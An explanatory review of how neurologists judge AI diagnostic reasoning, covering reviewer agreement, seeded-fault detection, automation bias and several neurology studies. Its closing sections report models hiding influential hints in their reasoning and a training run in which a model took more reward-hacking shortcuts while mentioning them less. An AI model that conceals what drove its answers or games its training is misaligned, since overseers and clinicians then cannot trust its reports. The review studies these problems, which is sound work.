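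In Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), trained internists reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died in hospital. They rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but the reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers. When one internist rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, the next was about as likely to rate it definitely not preventable (18%) as to agree (16%).

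These reviewers had medical training, full records and time, so a kappa of 0.2 for AI reasoning may reflect how hard it is to judge clinical work in general. Clinicians can also find it much easier to agree on what a patient has than on whether an argument for that diagnosis is good enough. *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians pick out the confirmed diagnosis in hospital cases from a fixed list of candidates, and two of them reached a kappa of 0.913 on 236 cases. When two clinicians in the same project judged whether an AI system's stated reasons supported a diagnostic code, kappa was 0.39.

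### Mistakes and legitimate differences

When two neurologists give opposite verdicts, one may have made a mistake, or both may hold a defensible view. The faults that the psychiatrists found in *DepressionAgent* illustrate both. In one video, the speaker made a general, educational remark about suicide risk, and the system treated it as the speaker's own experience. Anyone can check this by replaying the video, so a reviewer who approved the step would have missed a fault. In other cases, the system took a naturally quiet way of speaking as a sign of the slowed movement and speech that can accompany depression. Two psychiatrists watching the same video could reasonably disagree about how much the quietness means.

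In neurology, a misreported scan is like the first example, and deciding how much weight to give a positive amyloid test in an 82-year-old is often like the second. Even the reference diagnosis can be open to dispute. In the Deep-DxSearch study, three other physicians assessed why the system had failed in 216 cases, half of them common diseases and half rare. For the common diseases, they considered the reference diagnosis debatable in an average of 40 of 108 cases.

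The organisers can sort disagreements by showing each reviewer the passage that the other objected to, after both have locked their verdicts. There are three likely outcomes:

- The reviewer who approved the trajectory checks the record and accepts the objection. This was a missed fault.
- The reviewer who rejected it withdraws the objection, for example because the finding was on another page of the record. This was a false alarm.
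- Both keep their verdicts and can explain them, perhaps because they have different alternative diagnoses in mind or follow different guidelines. This is a legitimate difference, and the study should report it as one instead of forcing a consensus.

The third outcome limits how precise an approval rate can be. If neurologists legitimately differ about ten trajectories in 100, the rate can vary by up to ten points depending on whom the organisers invite, and better training will not change that. Missed faults, by contrast, make the rate too high whoever the reviewers are.

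This procedure examines only trajectories that at least one reviewer rejected, so it misses faults in those that every reviewer approved. The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose reviewers A and B each find ten real faults, five of which are the same. B found half of the faults that A found, so B's detection rate is about 50%, and there are probably about 20 faults in all. The two reviewers found 15 between them, so they probably both missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and catching again. The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, but some faults are hard for everyone to see, so the true number is usually higher than the estimate.

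### What a rejection rate depends on

Three quantities determine how many trajectories a reviewer rejects:

rejection rate = f·d + (1 − f)·a

Here f is the share of trajectories that are faulty, d is the detection rate (the share of faulty trajectories that the reviewer rejects), and a is the false-alarm rate (the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects). The first term counts justified rejections and the second counts mistaken ones. Solving for f gives

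f = (rejection rate − a) / (d − a)

Suppose neurologists approve 92% of a system's trajectories and reject 8%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Detection rate | Share of all trajectories that are faulty | Share of approved trajectories that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | under 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 7% |
| 30% | 21% | 16% |

The same 92% approval rate could occur whether almost none of the approved trajectories are faulty or one in six are. If reviewers mistakenly rejected 8% of sound trajectories, every rejection could be a mistake and the system might have no faults. Reviewing more trajectories would give a more precise estimate of the approval rate but would not narrow the range of possible fault rates.

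The formula also shows how a system can get worse while its approval rate rises. Suppose an early version has faults in 10% of its trajectories and reviewers detect 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, they approve 91.2% of all trajectories. The developers then train the system to write more convincingly, which makes faults harder to notice. The new version has faults in 15% of its trajectories, but reviewers detect only 40% of them and, with the same false-alarm rate, approve 92.3%.

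### Measuring detection with seeded faults

To measure the detection rate, the organisers need trajectories that they know to be faulty. They can take trajectories that several experts have checked, put one fault into each, and mix them with the ordinary ones. In a dementia case, the fault might be reporting a normal amyloid scan as positive, counting one scan as three separate findings, or leaving out the early hallucinations that point to dementia with Lewy bodies. Each reviewer should see only one version of a case, either the original or the altered one. The false-alarm rate is how often reviewers reject the originals, whose reasoning is sound.

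A rejection should count as detection only if the reviewer names the planted fault. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects a trajectory for its style gets credit for spotting an error in it. Detection rates should also be reported separately for each type of fault, since a reviewer might catch nearly every misread scan but few errors in weighing the evidence.

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. When an agent misreads a scan, its later steps usually build on the mistake, so the text stays consistent. If an organiser changes "normal" to "positive" in a finished trajectory, the later steps are still based on a normal scan, and reviewers can notice the contradiction. Planting the error and letting the agent write the rest from there is more realistic. A panel that expects planted faults may also search harder than usual, so the measured rate is likely to be an upper limit on detection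 in ordinary reading.

Even a few seeded faults can make the estimated range for the share of faulty trajectories much narrower. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. In the example with 8% rejections and 2% false alarms, this puts the share of faulty trajectories between about 7% and 13%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two figures.

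*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* describes one of the more systematic attempts to plant faults in clinical reasoning. Its framework, MedTraj, alters reasoning trajectories in seven ways. It can insert irrelevant steps, shuffle steps, multiply numbers by a random factor between two and ten, delete key steps, replace steps with reasoning about another question, add wrong steps before the correct ones, or add them after. A language model then scored the altered trajectories for qualities such as coherence, evidence and hallucination.

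Inserting irrelevant steps or replacing steps with unrelated ones lowered the overall automated score by 27% to 51%, while changing numbers or deleting key steps lowered it by only 4% to 7%. The score seems to respond more to disrupted text than to wrong facts. A neurologist could easily rank these errors the other way, because most readers would notice and ignore a paragraph about another patient, but a tau level five times too high could change the diagnosis.

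The study reports no rate at which physicians detected the planted faults. Three geriatricians rated a sample of its answers without seeing the automated scores. Two of them gave ratings of evidence, traceability and professionalism that agreed moderately well with the automated ranking (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, of 0.28 to 0.46), and the third doctor's ratings agreed less. All three agreed with it less on hallucination, and the study suggests that finding a specific false statement is harder than judging general quality. If so, physicians are weakest at the most important part of reviewing reasoning.

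The developers grouped about 87,000 trajectories from their pipeline by their scores, and 12.4% fell into a group that was coherent and well structured but usually reached the wrong answer. Reviewers without the reference diagnosis are most likely to approve these trajectories, so the figure gives a rough idea of how many would be hard to judge.

### How often physicians miss errors in AI advice

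Studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, directly measure how often physicians detect faulty advice. In most of these studies, the physicians' task was to make decisions using the advice, not to review it, so their detection rates may differ from those of a review panel.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to answer patients' messages using short AI drafts. The physicians were responsible for sending the replies. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of these errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Their detection rate of about one third is close to the lowest in the table above.

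*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI that covered the weaknesses of language models. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Despite this training, that group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no errors.

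Experience makes radiologists less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Similarly, a panel reviewing a good system may come to expect sound trajectories after seeing a long run of them, so seeded faults should appear throughout a session and not only at the start.

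According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models' fluent, confident style makes this bias worse, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this on agents' reasoning. Three physicians compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools, without knowing which version had written which text. The 315 cases all included medical images, and 34 concerned the nervous system. The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases (84.1%), although an automatic judge found the correct answer in only 110 of its outputs (34.9%). They must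 therefore have preferred its reasoning in at least 155 (265 − 110) of the 205 cases where its answer was wrong.

Physicians could prefer one version's reasoning without approving of it, since the other version's may have been worse. But the reasons they gave suggest that they relied heavily on what was visible in the text. In 119 of the 265 cases, they preferred the reasoning mainly because it cited literature or guidelines. In the 50 cases where they rejected the reasoning, they most often objected that it was circular or too long (21 cases), and less often that it misapplied evidence (15).

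The physicians did better when they ranked the final answers of three models by how willing they would be to follow each one. They ranked the version with tools first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong (23.9%). Yan and colleagues describe those 49 cases as over-reliance. That may overstate some of them, because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. Seeing several answers may have helped the physicians, since contradictory answers cannot all be right. A reviewer who reads a single trajectory has no other answers to compare it with.

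### A null result with two explanations

Frick and colleagues' project shows why the detection rate matters even when a review is careful and blinded. Their system reads a patient's admission note, ranks possible diagnoses and gives a reason for each. A verification step then compares the ranking with the diagnosis recorded at discharge. If that diagnosis is not ranked first or second, the model tries again, for up to four rounds. The researchers wanted to know whether this step also improved the written reasons.

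Two clinicians, both coauthors, judged diagnostic reasons from 42 admissions, produced with and without the verification step. They did not know which reasons were produced with it. A reason counted as valid if its facts came from the patient's record and supported the stated diagnosis. About 92% were valid in both conditions. The estimated effect of verification was −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.3 to 7.1. Reasons that passed verification were no better than those that failed it.

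One plausible explanation is that verification did not improve the reasoning, since it checks only where the correct diagnosis appears in the ranking. A model that tries dozens of times can get the diagnosis into second place without reasoning any better. Results from a later stage, in which the system assigned diagnostic codes, support this explanation. Clinicians judged that only 67% of the reasons supported the specific code, so they were clearly willing to object, yet verification again made no measurable difference. But the interval for that difference was wide, from −16.7 to 14.3 points.

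The other explanation is that the review could not have detected an improvement. Because 92% of reasons were already valid, the largest possible gain was eight points, and the interval includes a gain of seven. Detecting a rise from 92% to 96% would require about 550 admissions if the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, according to the usual formula for comparing two systems on the same cases.

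Missed faults would also have hidden an effect. If two versions have faulty shares f₁ and f₂, their rejection rates differ by only (f₁ − f₂)(d − a), where d is the reviewers' detection rate and a is their false-alarm rate. Suppose verification had cut the share of faulty reasons from 20% to 10%, and the clinicians detected 40% of faults with 2% false alarms. Approval would have risen from 90.4% to 94.2%, a difference well inside the published interval.

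Frick and colleagues point out that kappa was low because there were so few rejections, so agreement between the clinicians can't show whether they missed faults. They don't mention planting errors in the audit, which could have helped. If the clinicians had caught 18 of 20 planted errors, missed faults would be an unlikely explanation for the null result, and a larger sample could have resolved the remaining uncertainty. If they had caught only six, even 550 admissions would have been too few.

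## What have neurologists found when they reviewed AI reasoning?

Only a few studies have asked neurologists to judge what an AI system writes about patients, and they used very different review forms. Two neurologists marked diagnostic answers in *Specialized Large Language Model Outperforms Neurologists at Complex Diagnosis* (Barrit, Torcida and colleagues, 2025). Three neurologists rated texts about neuromuscular disease for *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, and two accepted or rejected proposed prescriptions for *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*. In a related review for *EEG-Video-R1* (2026), an expert checked a model's reasoning against electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity.

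| Study | Reviewers | What they judged | What the researchers hid | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrit and colleagues | Two senior neurologists | Answers to five cases by an AI system and 13 neurologists | That an AI system took part | 86% of points for the AI system, 55% for the neurologists |
| *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* | Two senior neurologists and a trainee | 11, 36 or 72 texts each | Which system wrote each text | Verifiability 0.67 to 1.65 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, for texts with cited evidence |
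| *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer* | Two paediatric neurologists | Proposed drugs and reasoning for 60 visits | How the researchers chose the cases | 87% of verdicts accepted the proposal |
| *EEG-Video-R1* | One EEG expert | Reasoning behind 25 correct answers | Not the correct answer, which the expert saw | Reasoning accurate in 64% of cases |

Comparing the 87% and 64% approval rates would be misleading. The epilepsy researchers deliberately included many patients for whom the model had chosen different drugs from the doctor, while the EEG expert saw only cases that the model had answered correctly.

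### Marking an AI system alongside neurologists

Barrit and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, with software that let it search neurology textbooks and other reference works. Newer models have long surpassed it, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The system and 13 neurologists, five of them senior residents, worked through five cases adapted from published ones. For each case, they first listed and justified the possible diagnoses, then received more information and gave a final diagnosis.

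Two senior neurologists marked the anonymised answers without knowing that an AI system had taken part. This is the most complete blinding of the four studies because it also prevents bias for or against AI.

The system earned 86% of the points and the neurologists averaged 55%, where 100% means the highest marks any participant received on each question. The rules probably explain part of the gap. In the first stage, the neurologists had to rely on memory while the system could search its textbooks, and the system scored 85% to their 46%. In the second stage, the neurologists could look things up too, and they scored 71% to the system's 88%.

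The marking scheme also rewarded long lists. In one case, reviewers could give a point for each of six groups of possible causes, and the system's instructions told it to work through the categories of disease one by one. Residents averaged 66% and board-certified neurologists 48%. Barrit and colleagues suggest this is because residents have broader, more recent training, but the scheme may also have favoured residents because they still take exams.

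The system received two zeros among its 20 marks. In one case, its list included the correct diagnosis, but a reviewer considered the last two diagnoses so far-fetched that the penalty reduced the mark to zero. In another, it first listed the correct diagnosis, neurosarcoidosis, but settled on nerve damage related to cancer, as did 11 of the 13 neurologists, and one reviewer gave it zero. The neurologists also averaged two zeros each, so the system's higher overall score did not come from getting fewer zeros.

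Five cases are too few to establish how often a system is right. Even if all five final diagnoses had been correct, the true accuracy could be as low as 57% by the Wilson interval, and this system missed one. The cases were also unusual, including intravascular lymphoma and neuroacanthocytosis, which most neurologists rarely see. The published versions may have been in the model's training data. The study does show that experienced neurologists could rate an AI system's answers above their colleagues' without knowing who had written them.

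### Rating texts with and without cited evidence

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* rated the qualities of whole texts instead of marking diagnoses. The researchers built a database of facts about six neuromuscular diseases, each linked to a published source. They wrote 36 scenarios about three pairs of easily confused diseases, such as myasthenia gravis and Lambert–Eaton syndrome, which both cause muscle weakness. GPT-4.1 wrote about each scenario twice, once from its own knowledge and once with evidence from the database, which it had to cite. Only 15 of the scenarios asked for a list of possible diagnoses, and the others concerned the course of a disease or its treatment.

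All three neurologists worked in Göttingen, but they read different numbers of texts. A senior neurologist read one text per scenario, half of them with cited evidence. A first-year trainee read all 72 texts. The neuromuscular specialist, who had helped refine 22 of the scenarios, read only 11 texts, about the inflammatory nerve diseases Guillain–Barré syndrome and chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP). The researchers left a fourth reviewer, a medical informatician, out of the main analysis because her scores did not vary on four of the five dimensions.

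The table gives each neurologist's average scores without and with cited evidence.

| Dimension | Senior neurologist | Trainee | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability: can a reader trace each claim to a source? | 2.35 → 4.00 | 3.03 → 3.69 | 2.50 → 3.80 |
| Actionability: can a doctor act without searching further? | 2.76 → 3.61 | 3.31 → 3.57 | 3.00 → 3.80 |
| Temporal precision: are there specific time windows? | 3.78 → 4.17 | 3.64 → 3.81 | 3.83 → 4.40 |
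| Safety if a non-specialist follows the text | 3.17 → 3.61 | 2.75 → 2.78 | 2.83 → 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.24 → 3.47 | 3.53 → 3.58 | 3.00 → 4.00 |

The rise in verifiability was statistically significant for all three neurologists, and the rise in actionability was significant for the two senior ones. The other differences also favoured cited evidence but could be due to chance. If approval required a score of at least 4, no reviewer's average safety score would have qualified, with or without citations.

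The blinding was incomplete. The researchers removed the systems' names, but the texts with evidence still contained article numbers and labels that graded each source as gold, silver or bronze, so anyone who had read a few texts could have sorted them into two groups. This matters little for verifiability, where reviewers were supposed to notice the citations, but references may also make a text look safer and more complete than it is, which could affect its scores on the other dimensions. The actionability question also asked whether the text was well supported, so reviewers partly scored the citations a second time.

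The trainee saw the smallest benefit and objected in written comments to citations for facts that specialists know by heart, such as the antibody types in myasthenia gravis. The researchers reply that a general practitioner who has never seen the disease would need those citations. That is plausible, although it is odd that the least experienced reviewer raised the objection. The trainee was also the only reviewer who saw both versions of every scenario, so the difference may come from the format rather than the reviewer's experience.

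### A citation that exists and a citation that supports the claim

Reviewers could more easily tell whether a text had sources than whether those sources were right. According to the researchers, a typical text without citations contains 28 clinical claims, and checking them all by hand would take about 70 minutes. They expected reviewers to spend about three or four minutes on each text. The instructions asked reviewers to look up one claim per text, which leaves most claims unchecked.

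This gap matters because language models can cite real articles that have nothing to do with the claim. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite an article for every claim, it produced 577 different article numbers. Of these, 15.3% belonged to relevant articles and 78.9% to real articles in unrelated fields. A hurried reviewer who looked up one of the unrelated articles would find a real paper and might not read far enough to notice that it was irrelevant.

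The database avoided most, but not all, such errors. The specialist noticed that a text about the prognosis of Guillain–Barré syndrome cited a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles and labelled it gold, the highest grade. To check support more widely, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare 200 cited claims with the abstracts of their sources. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims, contradicted 1%, and did neither for 46%, sometimes because the detail was only in the full article and sometimes because the article was about something else. The study's headline figure of 99% is therefore the share of claims that the abstracts did not contradict, a much lower standard than direct support.

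Language-model graders did worse than the neurologists at first. Three fast, inexpensive models scored the same kinds of text, plus a third set that GPT-4.1 had written from retrieved passages without article numbers. The researchers then had the models grade again, this time with a report on which citations existed and were relevant.

| Average verifiability score | Without the citation report | With the citation report |
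|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the database | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Retrieved passages | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| Model's own knowledge | 4.34 | 1.38 |

In the first round, the graders gave high scores to texts that merely sounded well informed. All three neurologists saw a clear difference between texts with and without citations, even though they had no report to help them. But they too were lenient with the texts without evidence, which averaged between 2.35 and 3.03. Those texts had almost no usable citations, and the form defined a score of 1 as no traceable claims. Perhaps the neurologists gave credit for claims they knew they could find in a textbook.

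In the second round, agreement among the graders rose from slightly below chance to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers write that only the citation report was new, but the graders also had new instructions to give a low score if the report listed no article numbers and a high one if most were real and relevant. Much of the agreement may therefore show that the graders followed the same instruction. If a human review form asks about sources, someone should still check the citations beforehand and give reviewers the results.

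The researchers also planted 15 false statements in the evidence. GPT-4.1 ignored 12, partly used one and repeated two, including the claim that corticosteroids, a standard treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, are harmful in that disease. The researchers count all 15 errors as detectable because a reader could trace each one to its citation. This differs from a detection rate for seeded faults, which would require neurologists to read the texts and notice the errors. A citation might even make a false claim more convincing to a reader who trusts citations.

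### Why two neurologists agreed on sources and not on safety

The senior neurologist and the specialist scored the same 11 texts independently. Their verifiability scores had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means both reviewers ranked the texts in the same order. Their safety scores had essentially no correlation (−0.09).

The researchers interpret the low figure as a real difference of opinion about what a general practitioner can safely do without a specialist. This makes sense, because to fill in the form the neurologists had to predict how a doctor they had never met would act. One neurologist may think that a doctor who reads "consider immunotherapy" will refer the patient, while another worries that the doctor will prescribe it.

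Eleven texts are too few to support the researchers' statement that the result "is not a measurement problem". A rough 95% confidence interval for the safety correlation runs from −0.65 to 0.55, so moderate agreement is still possible. A narrow range of scores can also hide agreement. The published average and spread imply that the specialist gave five of the six texts without evidence a 3 for safety, so there is almost no ranking to compare.

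The high correlation for verifiability is easier to achieve than it seems, because five of the 11 texts had visible citations and six did not. Two reviewers who gave higher scores to the texts with citations would have highly correlated scores even if they disagreed completely about which of those texts had the better sources. Correlations within each group would test this, but groups of five and six texts are too small.

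To get a usable safety rating, researchers could describe the reader more precisely. For example, they could ask, "Would you let a general practitioner who can reach a neurologist within a week act on this text?" Two reviewers would then have the same situation in mind, and any disagreement would be more about the text than about the doctor they imagined.

### Accepting a prescription and criticising the reasoning

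The epilepsy review comes closer to providing an approval rate for reasoning, although the task was choosing drugs rather than making a diagnosis. A language model read clinic notes about children with epilepsy in Uganda and proposed three drug regimens for each visit. Two paediatric neurologists independently reviewed 60 visits by 20 patients. They saw the notes, the model's reasoning, its three proposals and the treating doctor's prescription. For each visit, they indicated whether they agreed with the model, the doctor, both or neither.

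The researchers counted a verdict as acceptance if the neurologist agreed with the model, whether or not the neurologist also agreed with the doctor. The first neurologist accepted the model's output for 51 of the 60 visits (85%) and the second for 53 (88%). They gave the same verdict on 54 visits. These figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Second neurologist accepted | Second neurologist rejected |
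|---|---|---|
| First neurologist accepted | 49 | 2 |
| First neurologist rejected | 4 | 5 |

The approval rate is 82% if both neurologists have to accept, 87% if every verdict counts separately and 92% if one acceptance is enough. Agreement between the neurologists is 0.57 by Cohen's kappa and 0.87 by Gwet's AC1. The two measures differ mainly because the neurologists rarely rejected anything. Both neurologists rejected only five of the 11 visits that at least one of them rejected.

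The form made acceptance fairly easy because the model could give three options. One neurologist wrote that only the third option was acceptable, and another comment favoured the second. The approval rate might have been lower if the neurologists had judged only the model's first choice.

The neurologists also accepted proposals that differed from the doctor's prescription. The researchers had selected 13 of the 20 patients because the model had predicted their drugs incorrectly. The first neurologist rejected the model's proposals at nine visits, and so must have accepted at least four differing proposals if the model was wrong at only one visit for each of the 13 patients, or at least 30 if it was wrong at all 39 of their visits.

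This can happen even when the review is careful, because several drugs may suit the same child and the doctor's choice can depend on what the pharmacy has in stock. In one case, a neurologist agreed with the model's reasoning but also understood why the doctor had kept the child on valproate, which was working and was easier to obtain in Uganda than levetiracetam. The treating doctor's prescription is therefore a weaker standard than a reference diagnosis, since a different prescription may be equally good.

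### What the comments added to the acceptance rate

The written comments were more informative than the verdicts. The researchers sorted them into seven recurring faults:

- treating an old drug as current, or missing a change between visits
- misclassifying the seizures
- using an outdated age or weight, or failing to notice that a dose was too low
- ignoring which drugs were available locally
- staying with one drug when the child's history supported a combination
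- overlooking sedation or interactions between drugs
- blaming the drugs for a new seizure when an infection could have triggered it

A proposal can seem reasonable even when the reasoning has a serious weakness, as happened when the model misclassified seizures. A tonic–clonic seizure makes the whole body stiffen and jerk. It can start on both sides of the brain at once or begin in one area and spread, and the best drug may depend on how it starts. The model's reasoning was repeatedly that tonic–clonic seizures call for a drug that works against many seizure types. One neurologist objected that the child's EEG pointed to a single starting area. In the terms used for rating trajectories, this is a weighting fault, because the model gave more weight to how the seizure looked than to the EEG.

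The model's list of old and current drugs is an error of logical consistency because it contradicted the patient's record. Ignoring local supply is harder to classify, because the reasoning could be sound by international guidelines and still be useless to a family that cannot buy the drug. A reviewer would notice this problem only if they knew the local conditions.

The researchers used the neurologists' comments to build a second system, in which separate agents check the points the first model had missed. They measured how often one of a system's three proposals exactly matched the doctor's prescription. At the third visit, the match rate rose from 75.6% to 91.0% at the clinic that had supplied the reviewed cases. At a second clinic, whose cases the neurologists had not reviewed, it rose from 71.8% to 86.8%. Putting all the agents' instructions into a single prompt achieved about half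 of each gain. The faults the neurologists described were therefore common enough to affect results at both clinics, which could not be inferred from the 87% acceptance rate.

However, matching the doctor is easier at later visits because most prescriptions stay the same. At the two clinics, doctors left the drugs unchanged at 85% and 77% of second and third visits. In *PACE-RAG*, Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Parkinson's disease. Copying a patient's previous prescription scored 80.1% on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary drugs, and their AI system scored 80.8%.

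This also affects approval rates, because a neurologist can readily accept a plan to continue drugs that are working, and the model needs little reasoning to propose it. The system trained on the Ugandan doctors' prescriptions matched them at 82% of second visits and 84% of third visits, but when the doctor changed the drugs, those rates were only 39% and 56%. Reporting approval separately for visits with and without a drug change would reveal much more about the model's reasoning.

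In a further review, one neurologist read 120 outputs from two of the epilepsy systems and answered questions about seizure type, seizure activity, current drugs and the choice of treatment. Nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, so the only useful comparison came from the neurologist's comments. The neurologist found one system "easier to follow" because its three proposals were variations on one plan, whereas the other sometimes suggested different plans that were each reasonable. Clinicians may well prefer consistent options, but if the plan is wrong, three similar options make them less likely to notice.

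### Checking the reasoning against the original data

Most of these reviewers worked from written descriptions of patients. In *EEG-Video-R1*, which describes a model that analyses EEGs as video, the expert could also check the raw recording. Each time the model's reasoning mentioned a moment in the EEG, a link opened that moment in a clinical viewer, so the expert could see whether the signal matched the model's description.

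The expert rated the reasoning from 1 (wrong or invented) to 5 (accurate and clinically sound). Of 25 cases, 16 (64%) scored 4 or 5, six scored 3, and three scored lower. The model gave the correct answer in all 25, so in nine cases (36%) its answer was right but its reasoning was at best partly right. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share with accurate reasoning is wide, from 45% to 80%.

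Knowing the correct answer may have made the expert more generous, but access to the recording probably made the expert stricter. A reviewer with the recording can quickly reject a claim such as "rhythmic activity begins over the left temporal lobe at 42 seconds" if it is wrong, even though it sounds convincing to anyone who can't see the signal. Neurologists who review trajectories about Alzheimer's disease could likewise be given the MRI scan and the full laboratory report as well as the agent's summary.

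Experts can also agree well on faults in reasoning about images. In *BrainTRACE*, the two neuroradiologists agreed on whether a step contained a critical error in about 53 of 60 cases (kappa 0.77). Each found errors in roughly half of the steps, so they were much less likely to agree by chance than the reviewers in the epilepsy review. One of them had rescored the steps after the researchers finalised the definitions, which may have increased the agreement. Still, the result suggests that a clear definition and a sample with many faults can produce far more consistent verdicts than a general question about quality.

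None of the reviews described here scored logical consistency or weighting rationality separately, so neither has its own approval rate. Neurologists noticed faults in both, but recorded them in comments or as part of a broader rating.

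## Does the written reasoning show how the system reached its diagnosis?

Neurologists who score logical consistency and weighting rationality are judging the written text, however accurately they score it. They can judge its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to an expert, by reading it. Reading alone cannot establish faithfulness, which is how far the text reflects what actually determined the system's answer. To test that, someone has to change the system's input or its reasoning and see what happens to the diagnosis.

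### A convincing argument that played little part

Suppose a general practitioner refers a 71-year-old woman to a memory clinic with a letter that says "probable Alzheimer's disease". An agent reads her record, writes that her hippocampus is small for her age and that she recalled few words after a delay, and diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. A neurologist approves the trajectory because both findings are in the record and support the diagnosis. But without the letter, the agent would probably have given a different diagnosis.

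The letter is evidence, since general practitioners are often right, but the clinic wants a second opinion. If the agent mostly repeats the first one, a neurologist who treats the two as independent counts the same evidence twice, and when the general practitioner is wrong, the agent will argue for the wrong disease.

This trajectory cites a finding that had little influence on the diagnosis and omits one that had a lot. These are separate defects, and a system can avoid the first and still have the second. For example, the letter might prompt the agent to measure the hippocampus, and the measurement might then affect the diagnosis, but the written reasoning might cite only the measurement and leave out the letter. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors.

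Reviewers can use an agent's tool log to check whether it obtained the hippocampal volume it cites, but not whether that number affected the diagnosis. They also cannot rely on the scoring forms that medical schools use for clinical reasoning. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), those forms were not designed to detect unfaithful explanations.

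### Models often omit what influenced them

Researchers can test for omissions in a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model follows the hint and mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used this method on general questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues applied it to three models from 2025, using 100 medical exam questions. When they added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned the hint in its explanations in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did.

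A hint that states the answer is cruder than a referral letter, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat the hint as an instruction. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, readers could not have told from most of these explanations that there was a hint.

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians rate the same models' answers to patients' questions, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings for each model. Afolabi and colleagues describe this part as an assessment of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the questions and answers, so they were judging plausibility and accuracy. Their ratings also can't show whether they would have noticed the influence of the hints, because this was a separate experiment without hints.

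*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard tests without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. In neurology, a model might answer yes when asked whether a patient is more likely to have Alzheimer's disease than dementia with Lewy bodies, then answer yes to the reverse. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

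### Training can hide an influence without removing it

A result from Google suggests how training can make omissions in written reasoning more common. In a small training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

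If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

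Training a diagnostic system on reviewers' approval could have a similar effect. Neurologists might reject a trajectory that includes the sentence "the referral letter suggests Alzheimer's disease, so this is the likely diagnosis" and approve one that cites the MRI. A system trained on those verdicts could learn either to rely less on the letter or to stop mentioning it. Both would raise the approval rate, but only the first would change how the system diagnoses patients.

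This is an inference, because Google's run did not involve diagnosis and none of the clinical studies discussed here trained a system on neurologists' approval and then measured what influenced its answers. Developers who train on approval can check for the problem by separately measuring what influences the system's answers on cases kept out of training.

### Dementia reports written with missing data

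*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* could compare written explanations with the inputs' measured influence on the prediction because one model made the prediction and another wrote the explanation. The prediction model used cognitive tests, demographic details, MRI, amyloid PET, CSF and a genetic risk factor to estimate the probability that a patient with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months.

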